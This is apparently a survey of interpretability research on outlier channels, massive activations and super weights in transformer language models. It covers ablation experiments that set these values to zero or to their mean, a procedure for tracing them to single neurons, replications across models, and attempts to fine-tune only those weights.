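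Yu and colleagues report that the massive activation in Llama-7B has the same position and size regardless of the prompt. McClendon and colleagues ran ten unrelated passages through their 51-million-parameter model, and the three largest channels were the same each time.

The rest of the token's vector has surprisingly little effect on the vector's overall direction. Sun, Canziani and colleagues compared different spike tokens in Llama-2-7B using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The tokens' vectors differ before the emergence block, but afterwards their similarity is close to 1. Shi and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B texts from several tasks and found that the first token's vector pointed in nearly the same direction for all of them from the emergence block onwards.

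### Stability after fine-tuning

Further training rarely moves the largest outliers. Yu and colleagues found the super weights of Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct at the same coordinates as in the original models. This fits the earlier finding that most chat models keep their massive activations.

In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) tested this more broadly on smaller models. They fine-tuned eight models on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, and repeated each run with four random seeds. They counted a channel as an outlier if its variance across sentences was at least five times the average variance. Because this criterion depends on variance, it would miss a massive activation that has the same value for every sentence.

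GPT-2's top three outlier channels stayed the same after fine-tuning. GPT-2 and RoBERTa each had some channels that were outliers for every task and seed. The four most common outlier channels in BERT were also the four most common in DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate it.

Persistence was much weaker in the Pythia models. In the two smallest, no channel qualified as an outlier in more than 70% of the runs. Even in BERT, 62 different channels qualified at least once, compared with eight in GPT-2. Whether outlier channels survive fine-tuning therefore depends on the model, and a few of the largest survive most consistently.

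### Exceptions to persistence

Massive activations sometimes build up over several layers instead of appearing in one step. Fahradyan and colleagues found that they grew gradually from layer to layer in ResNet18, an image model with residual connections. In a small vision transformer, they appeared early and then grew over the next few layers.

Outliers may not always disappear by the end of the network. *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026), a paper on a new kind of residual connection, includes an ordinary transformer for comparison. It reports that this transformer's largest values appear after the seventh layer, persist, and keep rising just before the output. However, the measurement takes the three largest values over all tokens from 512 texts, so the late rise could come from different channels or tokens than the early one.

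That possibility is realistic because the last layer often has outlier channels of its own. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) ran 50,000 Wikipedia passages through each of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Pythia-12B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They recorded the vector from which each model predicts the next word, and they counted a channel as an outlier if its median value was among the most extreme 1% of all values in that layer.

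By this rule, the last layers of these models have between 4 and 36 outlier channels, most of which are not outliers in earlier layers. None of the last layers contained a massive activation, which is consistent with late layers having already cancelled them. The new outliers appear to come partly from the last down-projection and partly from large weights and biases in the final normalisation.

Positions also differ between models, even closely related ones. The super weight belongs to channel 3968 in Llama-7B and channel 2533 in Llama-2-7B, although both models have 4,096 channels and 32 blocks. Kovaleva and colleagues compared two versions of BERT-base with the same configuration, published by Google and Hugging Face, and found that the outliers were in different places and had different signs.

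Changing only the random seed can change which channels are largest. McClendon and colleagues compared three versions of Pythia-410m trained with different seeds. The three largest channels are 357, 130 and 966 in the first, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. These sets don't overlap, which is also what random selection from 1,024 channels would usually produce. When they trained their own 51-million-parameter model twice, the largest channel differed between runs, though channel 399 was in the top three both times. The number of large channels and the block where they first appear also varied with the seed.

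Within one training run, the positions of the outlier channels become fixed early. In Pythia-410m, the three channels that are largest at the end of training are already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest channel changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, which remained the largest from about step 5,000.

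## Removal experiments: how much depends on a few channels

An outlier could persist through thirty blocks without being useful. To test whether a model depends on it, researchers overwrite its values while the model runs and measure how much worse the predictions become. As a control, they usually do the same to an equal number of ordinary channels. The damage ranges from none to total collapse, depending on the model, the new value, and how many tokens and blocks the edit covers.

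### Removing outlier channels from BERT

BERT ends every block with LayerNorm, so setting the scaling factor γ_j and bias β_j to zero makes channel j zero for every token. Kovaleva and colleagues did this in all blocks at once. BERT-base has 12 blocks and two outlier channels, 308 and 381, so the edit changes 48 of 110 million parameters, or about 0.00004%.

BERT is trained to fill in masked words. The table shows the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on WikiText. The control column shows the average over 1,000 random selections of the same number of ordinary channels.

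| Model | Outlier channels | Parameters zeroed | Loss, unedited | Loss, random channels zeroed | Loss, outliers zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 16 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-medium | 2 | 32 | 2.00 | 2.04 | 3.21 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 48 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 144 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 72 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 48 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

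For RoBERTa, the increase means that the typical probability of the correct word falls by a factor of about 350. With two random channels turned off, RoBERTa still filled the gaps in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* sensibly. It predicted words like "dinner" and "never" when the two outlier channels were turned off instead, and got even some of the words that weren't masked wrong.

The size of the parameters does not fully explain the damage. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 pairs with the largest biases anywhere in BERT-base, the loss rose to 3.42. Zeroing the 24 with the largest scaling factors raised it only to 2.74. Zeroing 24 pairs at channels 308 and 381 raised it to 4.53, so it also matters that the parameters are at the same positions in every block. Disabling the two channels in only the first or last block did little harm, and the damage grew as the edit covered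 more blocks.

The researchers also fine-tuned BERT-base on GLUE, a collection of language tasks, and then disabled the two channels. The score on STS-B, which involves rating how similar two sentences are, fell 44.1 points from 88.8. Accuracy on MNLI, which involves judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell 27.9 points from 84.1. Disabling random pairs of channels changed these scores by at most 0.3 points. The two outliers affect tasks differently. Removing channel 308 alone lowered the STS-B score by 23.4 points and the score on CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement, by only 2.2. Removing channel 381 alone lowered STS-B by 4.4 points and CoLA by 22.2.

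Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the GLUE experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. Removing the outliers reduced average MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 58.4%, while removing two random channels left it at 84.5%. The average STS-B score fell from 89.0 to 35.7 without the outliers, but the standard deviation was 15 points, so a single run can't measure the drop precisely.

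Some channels met the size and position criteria, but removing them did little harm. Puccetti and colleagues therefore count a channel as an outlier only if removing it does at least five times the usual damage. Because this definition selects for important channels, the importance of outliers is not evidence that large channels generally matter.

Disabling a few channels also harms models that are not close relatives of BERT. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled two channels each in ELECTRA and XLNet, which raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In a GPT-2 model with 770 million parameters, disabling one channel raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six together multiplied perplexity by more than 300.

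In image models, the damage from removing outlier channels depends on the task. When Puccetti and colleagues removed two outlier channels from a vision transformer, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 84.9% on a test with 100 kinds of object, but only from 98.6% to 98.5% on a test with ten. Fahradyan and colleagues set the four largest activations in a smaller vision transformer to zero, and accuracy fell from 71.9% to 59.4%.

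### Removing outlier channels from larger language models

Dettmers and colleagues found at most seven outlier channels in each model they surveyed, and they ran two tests of removing them. Both tests set the channels to zero in the vectors that enter attention. In the first, they edited each layer separately and passed the normal values on to the next, so that errors could not build up. On average, the largest share of attention that a token gives to any single token fell from about 40% to about 20%. Removing seven random channels instead lowered it by at most 0.3%.

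In the second test, they let the altered values pass on through the model. Perplexity rose by between 600% and 1,000%, compared with 0.1% when they altered seven random channels. That increase would raise a perplexity of 13 to between 91 and 143. The damage is severe, but the model still predicts far better than chance.

### Setting massive activations to zero or to their mean

Massive activations occur at only a few tokens, so removing them is a much smaller edit. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) overwrote these values once, in the block where they first appear (block 1 in Llama-2-7B and block 3 in Llama-2-13B), then let the rest of the model run as usual. The edit changes at most four numbers in Llama-2-7B and two in Llama-2-13B.

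| Model | Edit | WikiText perplexity | C4 perplexity | PG-19 perplexity | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| Llama-2-7B | set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| Llama-2-7B | set to mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | none | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| Llama-2-13B | set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
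| Llama-2-13B | set to mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

The last column averages five tests of common sense and school science, with two to four possible answers per question. Random guessing would score about 40%, so both models do no better than guessing after the removal. The infinite perplexities are probably a numerical overflow. As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop.

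For the "set to mean" rows, the researchers replaced each massive activation with its average over 100 passages of RedPajama, then tested the models on other texts. The models performed almost exactly as before, even though a constant contains no information about the text being processed. So the models depend on a particular constant in these places and don't use the small variations around it. Sun, Chen and colleagues compare massive activations to a bias, the fixed term b in y = Wx + b.

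The largest activations vary little. In Llama-2-7B, the two largest by magnitude average 2,556.8 and −1,507.0, with standard deviations of 141.0 and 83.0, both 5.5% of the mean. In Llama-2-13B, the standard deviation is about 1% of the mean.

The mean edit keeps massive activations on the same tokens, and which tokens those are depends on the text. In Llama-2-7B, the second spike token is the first full stop or line break, wherever it appears, and the edit puts the constant there. The experiment therefore shows that the model does not need the exact values, but it does not test whether their location matters.

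### The objection that zero is an abnormal value

A channel may never have been zero during training, although researchers often treat zero as the absence of a signal. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) argues that, in removal experiments generally, zero is an arbitrary value to the model and not necessarily a neutral one. The damage might then come from the unfamiliar value rather than from losing the signal.

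Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from removing a component into two parts. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or conflict with everything else the model has computed. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that does the least harm. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right answer is "John". For the median attention head or feed-forward layer, the best constant did 33.0% as much damage as the mean and only 11.1% as much as zero, so most of the damage from zeroing came from the choice of zero.

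For many units, it makes little difference whether the activation is replaced with zero or with its mean, because the mean is close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares the two methods for units involved in grammar. The correlation between their effects is at least 0.988 in Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where the mean activations are tiny. It is only 0.541 in GPT-2, where the means are often well away from zero.

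Setting activations to zero moves massive activations the furthest from their normal range. Zero is 18 standard deviations from the usual value of the largest activation in Llama-2-7B, and almost 90 in Llama-2-13B. The median-sized activation that Sun, Chen and colleagues measured in Llama-2-7B averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3, so zero is well within its normal range. The usual controls don't account for this difference, because they match the number of edited values but not the size of the change.

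Normalisation then spreads the change to the whole vector. If the first token of Llama-2-7B holds 2,557 and −1,507 in its two massive channels, and the other 4,094 values have a root mean square of 0.5, the root mean square of the full vector is about 46. RMSNorm therefore shrinks an ordinary value of 0.5 to about 0.01. When the two massive values are set to zero, the same value becomes about 1, so editing two channels multiplies every other normalised value at that token by roughly ninety.

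The size of some failures also suggests that zeroing the activations pushes the model toward wrong predictions. When Owen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, perplexity on WikiText reached 26 million for Mistral and about 3 × 10²⁴ for Gemma. Assigning equal probability to every token in the vocabulary would give a perplexity of about 33,000 for Mistral and 256,000 for Gemma. To do so much worse than that, a model must put very high probability on wrong tokens.

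The objection is partly right. Replacing massive activations with their mean does almost no damage, and the best possible constant can do no more than the mean, so hardly any of the damage from zeroing is deletion in Li and Janson's sense. The collapse is therefore not evidence that massive activations store information about the text. It is still evidence that the model depends on them, because the later layers work properly only if the constant is there, just as a layer trained with a bias fails without it.

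Kovaleva et al. and Dettmers et al. only tested setting channels to zero, so their results don't show how much of the damage comes from losing the channels' information rather than from the value zero itself. One could check this in BERT by setting the scaling factor γ_j to zero and keeping the bias β_j, which would hold the channel at a constant value.

Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled channels 308 and 381 before fine-tuning BERT-base, so that the other weights could adjust. GLUE scores were then at most 2.9 points below the normal model's, compared with up to 44.1 points below when they disabled the channels after fine-tuning. The tasks evidently don't require these two channels. But GLUE is a lenient test of recovery, since even a BERT with random initial weights can learn many of its tasks fairly well.

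### When the mean is not enough

"Set to mean" can refer to several edits, and some of them do a lot of harm. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests two of them on the direction in the residual stream along which tokens differ most. Massive activations dominate this direction. The table shows the loss after replacing each token's component along it with the mean over all tokens or the mean at the same position in the text. The control removes a random direction.

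| Model | Unedited | Mean over all tokens | Mean at same position | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.929 | 4.728 | 3.933 | 3.938 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 2.968 | 3.379 | 3.271 | 2.969 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.600 | 4.610 | 2.600 | 2.599 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.578 | 8.443 | 4.437 | 2.585 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.759 | 3.089 | 2.761 | 2.759 |

Replacing a channel's value with its mean over all tokens works poorly because that mean combines a few spike tokens with many ordinary ones. At the first token, this replacement effectively removes the massive activation. Using the mean at the same position instead restores the first token's usual large value, which fully repairs Llama-3.1-8B and almost fully repairs GPT-2 and Gemma-2-9B.

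In Qwen-2.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B, much of the damage remains. One possible reason is that some of their spike tokens are delimiters, which fall at different positions in different texts, so taking the mean at each position averages out their spikes. Another is that the direction also carries useful information at ordinary tokens, which this edit overwrites.

*Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar failure in models that combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which takes less computation. Setting each massive-activation channel to its mean lowered accuracy on common-sense questions and raised perplexity, as did deleting the channels. Deleting four random channels changed little. The rule that substituting the mean is harmless therefore holds for a narrower edit, which sets the channels to their usual massive values at the tokens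 that normally have them.

Owen and colleagues computed separate means for the first token and for later spike tokens, because the spikes differ a lot in size. They overwrote only the values that were massive in each test passage.

### Models that tolerate removal

In their survey, Owen and colleagues used the one-time edit from Sun, Chen and colleagues but included the beginning-of-sequence token. The table shows ten of the models they tested.

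| Model | WikiText perplexity, unedited | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 101.73 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |

Setting the values to their mean restored the original perplexity to two decimal places in all ten models. In three further models, GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, even setting the values to zero changed perplexity by no more than 0.5% on any of the three text collections.

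Models without a gate in the feed-forward layer, such as GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B, more often tolerate the removal. But Falcon-7B also has no gate and its perplexity rises tenfold, while Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B have one and show little damage. Model family doesn't predict tolerance any better, since the Gemma models range from almost no damage to the worst in the table.

*Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, July 2026) found no such tolerance in GPT-2. Li took the three channels with the largest massive activations in each of three models and held them at zero, or at their median for that layer, in every block. The loss rose from 3.8 to 8.3 in GPT-2, from 3.4 to 9.2 in Pythia-410m and from 3.2 to 14.1 in Llama-3-8B. Clamping three random channels raised it by at most 0.18. The sample was only eight passages of 128 tokens, but the differences are far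 too large for the sample size to matter much.

Li also found that the first token's share of attention fell from 0.675 to 0.049 in Llama-3-8B but stayed about the same or rose in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m. So this edit can badly damage a model even if its attention sink remains.

### Masking channels in Qwen3-4B

Shi and colleagues report that removing channels can even help. They used a version of Qwen3-4B that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions. In the blocks after the massive activations emerge, they edited only the first token's input to attention, setting to zero the channels with the largest learned weights in the normalisation before attention. They left the residual stream unchanged.

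| Share of channels masked | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| none | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 |
| 30% | 64.88 |
| 50% | 64.74 |
| 70% | 64.63 |
| 100% | 37.89 |

Masking 10% of the channels raised accuracy only slightly on ARC-Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, from 86.69% to 87.54%, or ten more correct answers. The same method slightly lowered all five scores of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and gave mixed results in Qwen3-8B. These results are better evidence that masking does no harm than that it improves models.

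The experiment also doesn't show that Qwen3-4B can do without its massive activations, because it selects channels by their weights, not their activations. When Shi and colleagues masked the channels with the largest activations, ARC-Challenge accuracy fell to 29.10%, about the same as when they masked everything. Masking channels at random lowered it only to 57.52%.

Shi and colleagues describe the channels with large weights as the ones that amplify the token's dominant direction. Their figures make it doubtful that these include the main massive-activation channels. If they did, masking 70% of the channels by weight should have been about as harmful as masking the largest activations, but it left ARC-Challenge accuracy at 86.25%. Most likely, the massive-activation channels have small normalisation weights and so are not masked.

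Qwen3-4B showed a recovery similar to BERT's. When the researchers fine-tuned it with all of the first token's channels masked throughout, its average score was 62.24, compared with 37.89 when they applied the same mask only after training. Even a short period of training lets the other weights compensate for most of the loss on these benchmarks.

### Why the results differ

The experiments share the name "ablation" but make quite different edits:

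| Experiment | Place | Tokens | Blocks | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | residual stream | all | all | zero |
| Dettmers and colleagues | vectors entering attention | all | all | zero |
| Sun, Chen and colleagues; Owen and colleagues | residual stream | those with massive activations | one | zero or mean |
| Li | residual stream | all | all | zero or median |
| Shi and colleagues | vectors entering attention | first | all after emergence | zero |

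These differences probably explain why the GPT-2 results seem to conflict. Owen and colleagues changed a few values once, at the point where they first became massive, with little effect on GPT-2. Li overwrote whole channels at every token. Some GPT-2 channels are large at every position and extreme at the first, so Li's edit removed all-token outliers along with massive activations.

Li also repeated the edit in every block, so later layers could not restore the values. After a single edit, later layers can restore them, at least in models where several layers contribute to the massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations develop in more than one stage in Pythia-410m and Qwen2-7B, and that blocking one stage removes only part of their effect. This could also explain why Falcon-2-11B, whose largest values rise in several steps,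 tolerates a single edit. In Llama-2-7B, one layer writes nearly all of the massive activations, so a single edit removes them permanently.

Repeated writing cannot explain every case, because Gemma-7B collapses even though its largest values don't follow the usual pattern of a sharp rise, a plateau and a fall. Setting the values to zero in every block of Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B would show whether these models can work without the constant or restore it after a single edit.

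Which channel is removed can matter as much as how it is removed. In *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models*, Conzelmann, Catalan-Tatjer and Liu (2026) removed the largest channel from each of two models of similar design. LLaDA-8B is a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Without its largest channel, number 3848, its accuracy on a small set of school mathematics problems fell from 83% to 0%, and it answered one problem by repeating the word "buy". Llama-3.1-8B lost only 4 percentage points without its largest channel, number 291.

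Conzelmann and colleagues conclude that no single channel is essential in Llama the way channel 3848 is in LLaDA. However, channel 291 is not one of the three massive-activation channels that Li clamped in the closely related Llama-3-8B. Conzelmann and colleagues looked for large values in the normalised inputs to attention, averaged over tokens. This method easily detects LLaDA's outlier, which is large at every token, but can miss a channel that is very large only at the first token.

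## Tracing an outlier to its neuron by running the model

Removal experiments start from a channel that researchers already know is large. To find out why, they have to trace its value back to the layer that writes it and the neuron that supplies it. Yu and colleagues do this by running a model on a single prompt and looking for a block where a neuron and a channel spike together.

### The search, step by step

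A feed-forward layer's output in channel j is the sum over all neurons of W_down[j, k] · a_k. If one neuron has a huge value, and its weight for channel j is also unusually large, that one product swamps the thousands of others:

y_j ≈ W_down[j, k] · a_k

A spike among the values that enter the down-projection therefore reveals k, and a spike among the values that leave it reveals j. Yu and colleagues (2024, revised 2025) turn this into a procedure:

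1. Run one prompt through the model.
2. In every block, record the largest input to the down-projection (a neuron's value) and its largest output (a value for a channel).
3. Find the block where both spike.
4. Read neuron k from the position of the input spike, and channel j from the position of the output spike.
5. Check that W_down[j, k] · a_k makes up most of y_j.
6. Set entry [j, k] to zero and start again, until the largest activations have shrunk.

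The published code treats any value above 50 as a spike, according to the Ceramic AI blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill* (Wesel, 2025).

In Llama-7B, the inputs to the down-projections have a large spike only in block 2, at neuron 7003. The output of that block spikes at channel 3968, so the candidate weight is entry [3968, 7003] of its down-projection. That matrix has 4,096 rows and 11,008 columns, so finding the entry by deleting one weight at a time could take up to 45 million tests for this block alone.

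The last step matters when several neurons write to one channel. Llama-13B has two super weights in the same row of block 2, so channel 2231 still receives a large value after either one is removed. Most models that Yu and colleagues examined have at most three super weights. Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. The table lists the models whose super weights are all in one block and one channel. In some other models, several blocks write to the same channel.

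| Model | Block | Channel | Neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2231 | 2278 and 6939 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama-2-13B | 3 | 4743 | 7678 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-1B | 1 | 1764 | 1710 and 8041 |

The search can miss the source of an outlier. If fifty neurons with moderate values all pushed the same channel upwards, the output would spike but no single input would, so the procedure would find no candidate. It also examines only down-projections, although Sun, Canziani and colleagues found massive activations even in a model they trained without feed-forward layers.

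### Deleting one weight from Llama-7B

When Yu and colleagues zeroed this weight, the massive activation dropped by 75%. This confirms that the weight is the main source, whereas two spikes in the same block could be a coincidence. The remaining quarter must come from elsewhere, perhaps from other neurons.

They then measured the damage on seven tests of reading, science and common sense. As a control, they zeroed the 7,000 other weights with the largest magnitudes, some of which are larger than the super weight.

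| Llama-7B | Mean accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight zeroed, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 | 476 |

Random guessing would score about 29% on average, so the damaged model does only slightly better than chance. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%. Yu and colleagues also report that the damaged model assigns higher probability to common function words.

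Multiplying the super weight by a suitable factor above 1 raised Llama-7B's mean accuracy from 70.1% to 70.5%. A gain this small could easily come from trying many factors and keeping the best.

### What the massive activation does not explain

Yu and colleagues tested whether the weight matters only because it creates the massive activation (last row of the table). They deleted the weight but restored the massive activation in the block where it first appears, which recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy.

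Even that figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the repaired model's scores equal the original model's to two decimal places, while on the other five it recovered between 17% and 43% of the lost accuracy. Full recovery on any test would be surprising for a model with a perplexity of 721, so these two scores may be copying errors. Without them, the recovered share is about 31%. Measured by the model's loss instead of accuracy, it is only about 10%.

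This is puzzling because Llama-2-7B works almost perfectly when constants replace its massive activations. If deleting the weight only removed such a constant, restoring the constant should repair nearly all the damage.

One explanation is that the weight also affects the output at ordinary tokens. Neuron 7003 has some value at every token, and the super weight carries that value into channel 3968 each time. Yu and colleagues note that the weight should affect this channel for all tokens. Or the repair may have been incomplete. They describe the massive activation as a single number, but Llama-2-7B has a second spike token at the first full stop or line break. If Llama-7B has one too, restoring only the first spike would leave the second missing. Removing the weight's contribution only at ordinary tokens would distinguish these explanations.

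In an independent experiment on OLMo-1B, the forum post *Superweight Surgery* set entry [1764, 1710] of a weight matrix in block 1 to zero, which raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText-2 from 17.4 to 2,884. Given the prompt "Paris is in France. Tokyo is in", the damaged model continued with "the ocean" and then repeated itself. *Superweight Surgery* then froze every weight and trained a correction to row 1764 of the same matrix, so that the damaged model would imitate the original. After 400 training steps on a laptop, perplexity was 25.2, so the correction had removed 93% of the increase in loss.

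The correction spread the repair over many other entries in the row rather than simply restoring the missing weight. Keeping only its 16 largest entries made the model much worse again. So OLMo-1B needs suitable values in channel 1764, but other neurons can supply most of them. The repair also acts on the channel at every token, which may be why it worked so much better than restoring one activation in Llama-7B. But this comparison is loose because the models differ and only one of the repairs involved training.

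### From one weight to the whole neuron

A neuron may write to more outlier channels than a list of super weights shows. Yu and colleagues list only one super weight for Llama-2-7B, at channel 2533, although channel 1415 also holds massive activations. In *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, Su, Li and colleagues (2025) used the same search on LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model whose language part derives from Llama-2-7B. They found two super weights in block 1, [1415, 7890] and [2533, 7890], so neuron 7890 writes to both channels. After they removed both weights, the model answered a question about the number on a baseball player's shirt with repeated fragments such as "Op" and "quin".

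A search that did not start from spikes found critical neurons in the same part of the model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) describes masking neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B in order of estimated importance until the model failed. Masking just five neurons, three in block 1 and two in block 30, raised perplexity more than a hundredfold. In Llama-2-7B, the massive activations emerge in block 1 and are cancelled in block 30.

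The same search had to mask at least 1,200 neurons before a second model, InstructBLIP, collapsed. Its language model is derived from the original Llama-7B, which collapses when a single weight is zeroed. The 1,200 figure therefore probably reflects the order in which the search masked neurons more than the model's robustness.

### Replication in ten models

In July 2026, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal experiment in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*. For five models, they used coordinates that came from tracing spikes and that they credit to Yu and colleagues. For another five, they had no such coordinates, so they zeroed the two largest weights they could find in the down-projections. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%.

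| Model | Selected by | Weights zeroed | WikiText-2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | spikes | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | spikes | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | spikes | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | spikes | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | spikes | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
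| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | size | 2 | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | size | 2 | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | size | 2 | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | size | 2 | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | size | 2 | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The first five rows confirm the original finding. OLMo-7B kept much of its accuracy, perhaps because the test only requires ranking four given answers, which a model can sometimes do even when it can no longer write sensible text. Subramanian and colleagues also zeroed only two of the four super weights published for that model. The source of the Llama-3-8B coordinates is unclear, since neither the original paper nor Apple's published summary lists that model.

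They also checked whether one prompt is enough to find the important weights. They ran 1,000 random passages from WikiText-2 through OLMo-1B and listed the weights that produced the largest spikes in each. Nine weights appeared on every list, the next most frequent appeared on 63% of them, and 58 different weights appeared at least once. A single prompt will find the most consistent weights but may add some that depend on the text. Appearing on every list doesn't prove that a weight is important, since Yu and colleagues report only two super weights for this model.

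### Why size is a poor guide

In the last five rows of the table, zeroing the largest weights changed almost nothing. Removing the largest weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B did no harm, even though they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B. Ranking weights by size therefore doesn't find the critical ones.

This follows from the formula for y_j, in which each weight is multiplied by its neuron's value. With invented numbers, a weight of 1.2 adds at most 0.12 to its channel if its neuron never exceeds 0.1, while a weight of 0.8 adds 400 if its neuron reaches 500. Ranking weights by size ignores the neuron's value, which usually varies far more than the weight.

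Subramanian and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the damage "does not universally apply to all LLMs". Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they changed the models and the search method at the same time. The five unaffected models might have no critical weights, or ranking weights by size might have missed them.

The ranking did miss them in at least one case. Su, Li and colleagues traced spikes in Llama-3.2-1B and found four super weights in neuron 1417 of block 1, at channels 400, 698, 1159 and 2029. When they removed these weights, the model answered the equation 3x + 7 = 25 with meaningless repeated syllables, but still solved it when they removed random weights instead. This is a single printed example, but it fits the collapse that Owen and colleagues saw when they zeroed this model's massive activations.

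Owen and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B collapses without its massive activations, so spike tracing should find weights in it whose deletion does great damage. They also found that Gemma-2-9B still works quite well after a single removal of its massive activations, so it may really have no weight whose deletion would make it collapse.

A model can also depend on several neurons jointly. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports four critical neurons in each of the instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B models. Masking all four raised perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude, but masking any smaller subset did only mild harm. An experiment that deletes two weights could easily miss such a group. If neuron 1417 were one of the four, masking it alone should have caused severe harm, so the two searches probably found different neurons.

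### Training these weights alone

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might be an efficient way to adapt a model to a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tried this on the two OLMo models by freezing all the other weights and training the selected ones on 2,251 ARC-Easy questions. The table shows the results for OLMo-1B.

| What they trained | Trainable numbers | ARC-Easy accuracy |
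|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 60.65% |
| top weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| top weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| top weights and their neighbours in the matrix | about 36,900 | 25.59% |
| random positions in the down-projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| low-rank change to the down-projections | 1.31 million | 68.77% |

Training the top weights reduced the model to guessing, no matter how many were trained. OLMo-7B's score fell from 73.3% to about 26%. The loss on the training questions went down, but perplexity on other text rose sharply.

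The random positions serve as a control. Training them raised accuracy, even though they come from the same kind of matrix and are exactly as numerous as the positions in one of the failed runs. The failure therefore can't be due just to training so few weights or to training weights in the down-projections. The control has only one random seed and one model, but a gap of 38 percentage points is unlikely to be chance.

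The last row uses LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix, changing all its entries together. LoRA also worked when Subramanian and colleagues applied it only to the attention layers, which left every super weight untouched. OLMo-1B scored 66.88% with this setup.

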